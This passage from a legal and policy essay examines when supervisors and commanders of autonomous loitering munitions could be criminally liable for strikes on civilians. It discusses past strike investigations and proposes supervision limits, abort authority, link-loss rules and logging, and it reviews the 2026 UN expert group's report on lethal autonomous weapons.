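| Breach of the duty of supervision (Germany, section 14) | Intention | 5 years |
| Negligent killing (Germany, ordinary criminal code) | Negligence | 5 years |

Section 14 is narrower than its title suggests because, like command responsibility, it requires a crime by the subordinate. It does not apply if the supervisor honestly believed the label "tank". Dereliction does not require a crime by the subordinate, so an American commander could be guilty of it even if the supervisor was innocent.

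In April 2002 an American F-16 pilot, Harry Schmidt, bombed Canadian soldiers who were training near Kandahar, killing four. The Air Force charged Schmidt with involuntary manslaughter and dereliction. It brought the same charges against the flight leader, William Umbach, who had not dropped the bomb but was responsible for controlling the flight. It later dropped the criminal charges against both. Umbach received a reprimand and retired. Schmidt received a reprimand and a fine of about $5,700 for dereliction, in a disciplinary proceeding instead of a trial. Umbach's case suggests that a military can bring criminal charges against someone for failing to stop another person's strike, but that such charges may not reach a court.

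### Honest error or lenient investigators

Nobody went to prison over the strikes in Kunduz, Kabul and Uruzgan, on the Gaza beach, or on the World Central Kitchen convoy, or over the shootdowns by the USS Vincennes and Patriot batteries. This may be because criminal law rightly doesn't punish honest mistakes, or because militaries that investigate themselves rarely find fault.

There is good evidence that some of these strikes were honest mistakes. Binskin, who worked for one victim's government, agreed that the IDF had not knowingly attacked aid workers, and thought the early dismissals and reprimands were appropriate. Civilian investigators have sometimes reached similar conclusions. In September 2009 a German colonel, Georg Klein, watched a video feed of two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz and ordered American aircraft to bomb them, killing dozens of civilians. Germany's federal prosecutor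 closed the case in 2010 because Klein had believed only insurgents were there. The European Court of Human Rights found in 2021 that the German investigation had been adequate.

Honest error is a much weaker explanation for why prosecutors brought no lesser charges. CENTCOM's commanders chose administrative penalties for the Kunduz strike partly because the errors were unintentional. But their own investigators had found that the ground commander wilfully violated the rules of engagement, and a charge based on that violation would not have required proof that he knew the building was a hospital. In Gaza, the IDF itself had found that staff broke its procedures between strikes. Legal Action Worldwide (2026), a legal charity, called the decision not to investigate "an attempt to sweep the truth under the carpet". The evidence does not go that far, but the prosecutors did not explain the most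 damaging finding.

Admiral Bradley and others in the command centre watched the two survivors of the American boat strike of September 2025 for about 41 minutes before the second strike, KRDO reported. That makes it hard to describe the second strike as a hasty mistake too, and the dispute is about a deliberate decision. The military lawyer on duty thought the second strike would be legal, which may help their defence.

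Military prosecutors sometimes open criminal investigations, as they did in two of the five decisions that the IDF announced in August 2026. One investigation concerns the deaths of the child Hind Rajab and the paramedics sent to rescue her, and the other the killing of 15 Palestinians, including medical workers, at Tel al-Sultan. Troops on the ground fired in both cases. PBS's *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab* reports that in the second case the military said the vehicles had approached without emergency signals, then withdrew this account after footage showed their lights flashing. Evidence from outside the military may therefore affect whether a case goes forward, but it will usually not show what appeared on a supervisor's screen.

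These famous cases are not a representative sample, and militaries have some legitimate reasons for preferring administrative measures, which are quicker and need less proof. The IDF's fact-finding team can compel soldiers to cooperate, but military police cannot use its report as evidence and have to start the investigation again. Honest error probably explains most of the cases that led to no war-crimes trial, but leniency better explains the lack of charges where investigators had already found serious breaches of orders.

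Scrutiny of American strikes may now decrease. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration ended the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm in 2025 and dismissed inspectors general. But a later government could reopen a case against a supervisor, because American military law sets no time limit for prosecuting murder.

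### The lesser charges and the two buses

Suppose the unit in the bus example is American and the supervisor honestly mistook the second bus for a tank. A court martial could still convict them of negligent homicide if a reasonably careful supervisor would have recognised the bus and aborted within the 9 seconds available. The case would be strong if they had seen what the first munition hit, and weaker if they had been trained to trust the label over the picture. The basic offence of dereliction, which carries at most three months' confinement, is easier to prove because it does not depend on whether an abort would have saved anyone.

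If the supervisor recognised the bus and let the munition continue, wilful dereliction would fit, but its two-year maximum sentence is very low for knowingly letting a busload of people die. A prosecutor should consider murder first, and might accept a plea to dereliction if the evidence of what the supervisor understood was weak.

The commander had a duty to oversee the supervisor, so an American court could convict the commander of dereliction for ignoring the feed, whatever the supervisor believed. Under section 14, a German prosecutor would first have to prove that the supervisor committed a crime, and then that a careful commander would have foreseen it. Foreseeability is hard to prove when the commander had only 5 seconds to react after the second lock-on, but easier if the supervisor had visibly let the first bus burn without touching the controls. The observer is guilty of dereliction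 only if they neglected orders to warn the supervisor.

A charge against the supervisor over the first bus would be realistic only if they were not watching, or if the picture plainly showed a bus in time to abort.

A supervisor who believed the label would probably not face trial over either bus. The officers dismissed over the WCK convoy had about two minutes between strikes and avoided a criminal investigation. The supervisor had 40 seconds between the first impact and the second lock-on, and did not fire. The supervisor would most likely be removed from the post and reprimanded, unless a recording shows that they knew the target was a bus.

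## How to set up supervision and records so that responsibility can be established

A commander's choices before launch largely determine how long a supervisor has to act, what the supervisor can see, and whether investigators can later prove either. The law leaves most of these choices open, so the commander and legal adviser have to make them. They can sensibly start with the supervisor's workload.

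### How many weapons one person watches

The safest limit on how many weapons one supervisor watches assumes that they all lock on at once. It is the number of seconds in which an abort would still work, divided by the seconds it takes to check one alert. In the bus example, 9 divided by 4 is just over 2, so one supervisor can reliably watch two munitions. Watching eight would require at least 35 seconds between lock-on and impact, with 32 for the checks and 3 for the delays.

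A commander who finds this too strict can estimate how often alerts will overlap. Suppose that when one munition locks on, each of the others has a 10 per cent chance of doing so within the same few seconds. If at least two others do, the supervisor has more alerts than they can check. The chance of that is about 3 per cent with four munitions, 15 per cent with eight and 45 per cent with sixteen. On a road where vehicles travel in columns, lock-ons would cluster, so the chances would probably be higher.

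Under the strict limit of two munitions per supervisor, eight munitions need four supervisors, and militaries buy autonomous weapons partly to reduce staffing. Software that lets only two munitions attack at a time while the rest circle would require fewer supervisors, though some tanks would escape. Overload is easy to find in the logs, because munitions will have hit their targets before anyone opened their pictures. If that happens in exercises, each supervisor has too many munitions.

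### Limits on area, duration, targets and attacks

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the UN expert group in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), lists limits for states to set on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon may carry out by itself. It gives no figures, so the commander has to supply them. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the group's final session, the ICRC points out that the proposed measures set no maximum area or time.

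The area limit is usually the most useful of the four, because a munition cannot misidentify a bus as a tank where there are no buses. A boundary a few hundred metres from the road would have protected both buses in the example. But tanks use roads too, so the unit might lose the targets it most wanted. A short time window between scheduled buses would lose fewer targets, but it fails if a bus runs late. A unit that keeps extending the area or the time by radio, without checking again for civilian traffic, no longer has a real limit.

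The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes that autonomous weapons target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The aim is to exclude objects that are lawful targets only temporarily, such as a civilian bus that carries soldiers one day and ordinary passengers the next. The munitions in the example of a bus mistaken for a tank already meet this restriction, because their target profile covers only tanks. Keeping buses out of the profile does not prevent the software from making that mistake.

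A limit on the number of attacks helps with that error. At the 5 per cent error rate assumed earlier, cutting the attacks from eight to three lowers the chance of hitting any civilian vehicle from 34 per cent to 14 per cent. Someone also has to look at the results before authorising more attacks, though a commander under pressure may simply renew the authorisation each time without looking. The limit also reduces the firepower available.

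### What the display must show

The display should show the camera picture more prominently than the label, because people tend to accept a machine's answer once they have seen it. It should also show how old the picture is, how many seconds remain to abort and what the last munition hit. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The December 2025 draft calls for "understandable human-machine interfaces" and measures against automation bias, but describes neither.

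A stronger measure is to hide the label until the supervisor has entered what they see. A supervisor who enters "bus" and then sees the label "tank" knows there is a conflict, and so does anyone who later reads the log. The extra step might take 2 of the 9 usable seconds, and it would be pointless against incoming missiles that the supervisor cannot see. Software can also give a wrong label a high confidence score when a vehicle is unlike anything in its training data, so showing "tank, 97%" may make a bad label more persuasive.

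Planting mislabelled buses in training runs is a fairly simple way to test the display. A supervisor who accepts most of the wrong labels in training will probably accept them in combat, and a commander who has read the training results can hardly claim to be surprised when that happens.

### Who may abort without asking

The supervisor should be able to abort without permission. Asking for it could use up 4 of the 9 seconds, and a commander on a busy radio channel may not answer. Some aborts will be mistaken, and the unit will waste munitions and let tanks escape. Those losses matter much less than the deaths of a busload of people. But mistakenly aborting a ship's missile defence could kill the crew, so a navy has better reason to restrict who can give the command.

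The commander should have an abort control too, and the order should state that neither person may wait for the other before aborting. A written list of names and powers for each shift would settle most questions about who is responsible for what. An observer who is given a pause button and the task of using it could be liable for not pressing it.

Permission to abort does little good if supervisors suffer for using it. If aborts become rare after a commander reprimands someone for wasting a munition, the unit has a problem that a reviewer will not find by reading its written rules.

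### What happens when the link fails

A munition that loses its link to the console can keep attacking, circle until the link returns, fly home or destroy itself. Near civilians, the safest design lets it attack only while it keeps receiving a short, repeated signal from the console, and makes it stop attacking if, say, 3 seconds pass without one.

The drawback is that an enemy with a jammer can disarm every munition at once, which is probably why some manufacturers build drones that need no link. Air defence is also a hard case. Singapore's delegate told the Geneva group that incoming threats can leave only seconds, too few for a person to intervene meaningfully. A naval gun on the open sea might reasonably keep firing after losing its link, since the ship could be lost if the gun stopped and few civilians are nearby.

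Directive 3000.09 is stricter about semi-autonomous weapons than autonomous ones when contact is lost. A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not then attack targets that no operator had selected. An autonomous weapon may continue, but it must finish within the time and area its users intended, or else stop or request further instructions. The December 2025 draft is looser still, because it calls for people to be able to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" for the weapon to be able to destroy or neutralise itself. A munition that nobody can stop but that destroys itself after half an hour would satisfy this wording, even though it could hit both buses first.

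The records show failure most clearly when an attack began after the last signal from the console. Frequent short signal dropouts that the crew has learned to ignore are an earlier warning.

### When one error must halt every weapon

The unit has to decide before launch what counts as an error. Proving that a munition hit civilians may take hours, so suspicion has to be enough to order a halt, for instance when a target's label conflicts with the picture or nobody can tell what a munition struck. The halt should cover every munition running the same software, including those of neighbouring units, because they probably share the fault.

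The most cautious version holds all remaining munitions after each strike until the supervisor confirms what the strike hit and clears them for use. If the supervisor freezes, the next attack does not begin.

Halts use up fuel and give the enemy time to scatter. An enemy who learned of the rule could also disguise tanks as buses to trigger it. If friendly troops need the munitions at once, the commander could allow attacks on targets that a person approves one by one. Otherwise the commander should decide when to restart and record the reason. A unit that resumes within seconds of every halt, giving the same reason each time, is probably not checking anything.

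### The records an investigator needs

Bo and colleagues expect autonomous weapons to make investigations harder in some ways and easier in others. Opaque AI and unpredictable behaviour complicate the evidence, while digital logs and audits could help to trace conduct to particular people. They also think the practical effect is poorly understood, and want states to identify the technical features that make tracing harder and to explain how they investigate harmful incidents. For a watcher's liability, the following records matter most:

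| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Recording of each screen as displayed, with sound | What could the watcher see, and what did they say about it? |
| Alerts, with the time each one appeared | When did the usable time begin? |
| Machine labels and confidence scores | What did the software report, and did it conflict with the picture? |
| Operator inputs | Which pictures did the watcher open, and did they try to abort? |
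| State of the data link | Would an abort have reached the munition? |
| Orders, rules of engagement and duty roster | Who had a duty to act, and who could give orders to whom? |
| Software version, test reports and training records | What did the launcher and commander know about errors, and had the unit prepared the supervisor? |
| The munition's path and target data up to impact | What would an abort have achieved? |

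Recordings must include the operator's screen as well as the munition's camera video, because the original video may be sharper than the version that reached the console. A bus that is obvious in the archived video may have been a grey smudge in one of eight small windows.

All the clocks must agree. Suppose the console log shows the supervisor pressing abort at 14:00:50, a second before the deadline. If the console's clock runs 3 seconds behind the munition's, the supervisor actually pressed it at 14:00:53, after the impact. An investigator who missed the discrepancy would blame a faulty abort control when the supervisor had decided too late.

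When an autonomous weapon system is a network, the log has to identify which components contributed to each attack. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari describes systems in which one sensor spots a target, another component validates it and a third attacks, with different components taking each role as circumstances change.

Since the munition destroys itself on impact, it must transmit its data beforehand. A copy should go straight to a headquarters outside the unit, where the commander cannot alter it. Transmission takes bandwidth, and an enemy who captured the records would learn a lot about the weapon. Supervisors may dislike constant recording, but the records can clear them, for example by showing that too many alerts arrived at once.

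### What states have accepted

The Geneva group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news magazine, compares it with the chair's June draft and finds that several safeguards had gone:

- the requirement that states be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how a weapon operates
- the limit on the number of attacks
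- the rule that a weapon may not substantially change its targets or mission parameters without human approval
- the review of later modifications to a weapon

The final report leaves out the word "traceability", although Italy had called traceability an important safeguard. This omission matters most to an investigator. Russia, India and Israel had objected that terms such as "traceability" were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham then defined traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and actions. This definition answers the objection fairly well and is close to a summary of the records listed above.

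*Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting, records the group's chair saying that the adopted report contains a requirement of control and human judgement, measures to reduce risks, and measures on responsibility and accountability. The order of the words was disputed. Israel preferred "control and human judgment" because "human judgment and control" could suggest continuous human control of the weapon. On Israel's reading, a military can exercise its judgement through design, planning and activation, so the phrase does not require a supervisor.

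The December 2025 draft included deactivation, understandable interfaces, automation bias, the chain of command and internal investigations. During the final session, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to keep the ability to deactivate a weapon. 한겨레21 lists none of the five among the deletions, so they probably survived in some form. But the adopted wording differs from the draft, so a legal adviser should quote only the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. France said afterwards that the practical side of accountability still needed work.

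The adopted elements are not binding. On November 21, 2026, the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which the group meets, gave it two more years to draft an instrument. Jurist reports that they will decide whether it is binding only once the drafting is finished. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), but the convention works by consensus. The main positions are some way apart:

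- *The ICRC* wants a binding treaty that keeps the control measures and also bans autonomous weapons that target people.
- *Campaigners* want the same precautions to become law. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) argues that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) considers the September report weaker than the progress made in the talks, but sufficient to start negotiating.
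- *The United States* prefers voluntary norms. It wants more work on how existing law applies and an exchange of national practice.
- *Russia* sees no convincing case for new restrictions. It accepts that human control is important but would let each state choose its form.
- *Turkey* opposes any step towards a binding treaty. In the United Nations transcript, it adds that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data, which foreign investigators might need.

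None of these texts creates a criminal-law duty for individual supervisors. The December 2025 draft affirms that individuals remain responsible under "applicable international law", meaning the existing rules, and places the duty to investigate on states. Directive 3000.09 is internal policy, so breaching it is not a war crime, though an American supervisor who ignores it might be guilty of dereliction.

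A commander can make the supervisor's duty much clearer with a one-sentence written order, such as "The supervisor on duty must abort any attack on a vehicle that does not look like a tank, and needs no permission." The order could not by itself make a failure to abort a war crime, but it would establish who had the duty and make a charge of dereliction straightforward.

### The bus example redesigned

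Suppose the unit follows most of this advice. Two supervisors watch four munitions each. Impact comes 20 seconds after lock-on instead of 12, which leaves 17 usable seconds, enough for four 4-second checks. After any strike, all the other munitions hold until the supervisor who watched the strike releases them. A munition that receives no signal from its console for 3 seconds stops attacking. The supervisors and the commander can each abort without asking permission.

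| Situation | Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts after the first strike | Second bus hit at 14:00:52 | Munitions stay on hold and the second bus survives |
| Supervisor releases the munitions, and one locks on to the second bus at 14:00:40 | 9 seconds to abort | 17 seconds to abort |
| The same, but three other alerts come first | Too late | 5 seconds left for a 4-second check |
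| Link fails for good at 14:00:30 | Second bus hit | Munitions stop at 14:00:33 |

The redesign gives the supervisor more time to save the first bus, but the bus is still at risk unless the unit also moves the boundary away from the road.

A munition can now hit the second bus only if the supervisor releases it. If smoke hid the first wreck and the supervisor mistook it for a tank, that may be an honest mistake, and the screen recording would support their account. If they said "that's a bus" and pressed release anyway, the prosecutor has evidence of a deliberate act by an identified person at a recorded time, and relies much less on the disputed law of omissions. A court that accepts recklessness could convict on that evidence. The ICC might still acquit if the supervisor knew only that another bus was at risk. The ICC case is stronger if they then recognised the second bus on the screen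 and let the attack continue, because they both released the munition and watched it strike.

The commander's position also changes. If the log shows that the commander told the supervisor to release the munitions, the charge could be ordering the crime. If the commander said nothing, the longer silence is harder to explain, because they had 17 seconds and a control of their own.

The hold slows the attack. If confirming each strike takes 10 seconds, destroying eight tanks takes at least 70 seconds longer, and a column can scatter in that time. A commander could reasonably do without the hold against tanks in empty country, but that decision would be difficult to defend on a road that buses use regularly.
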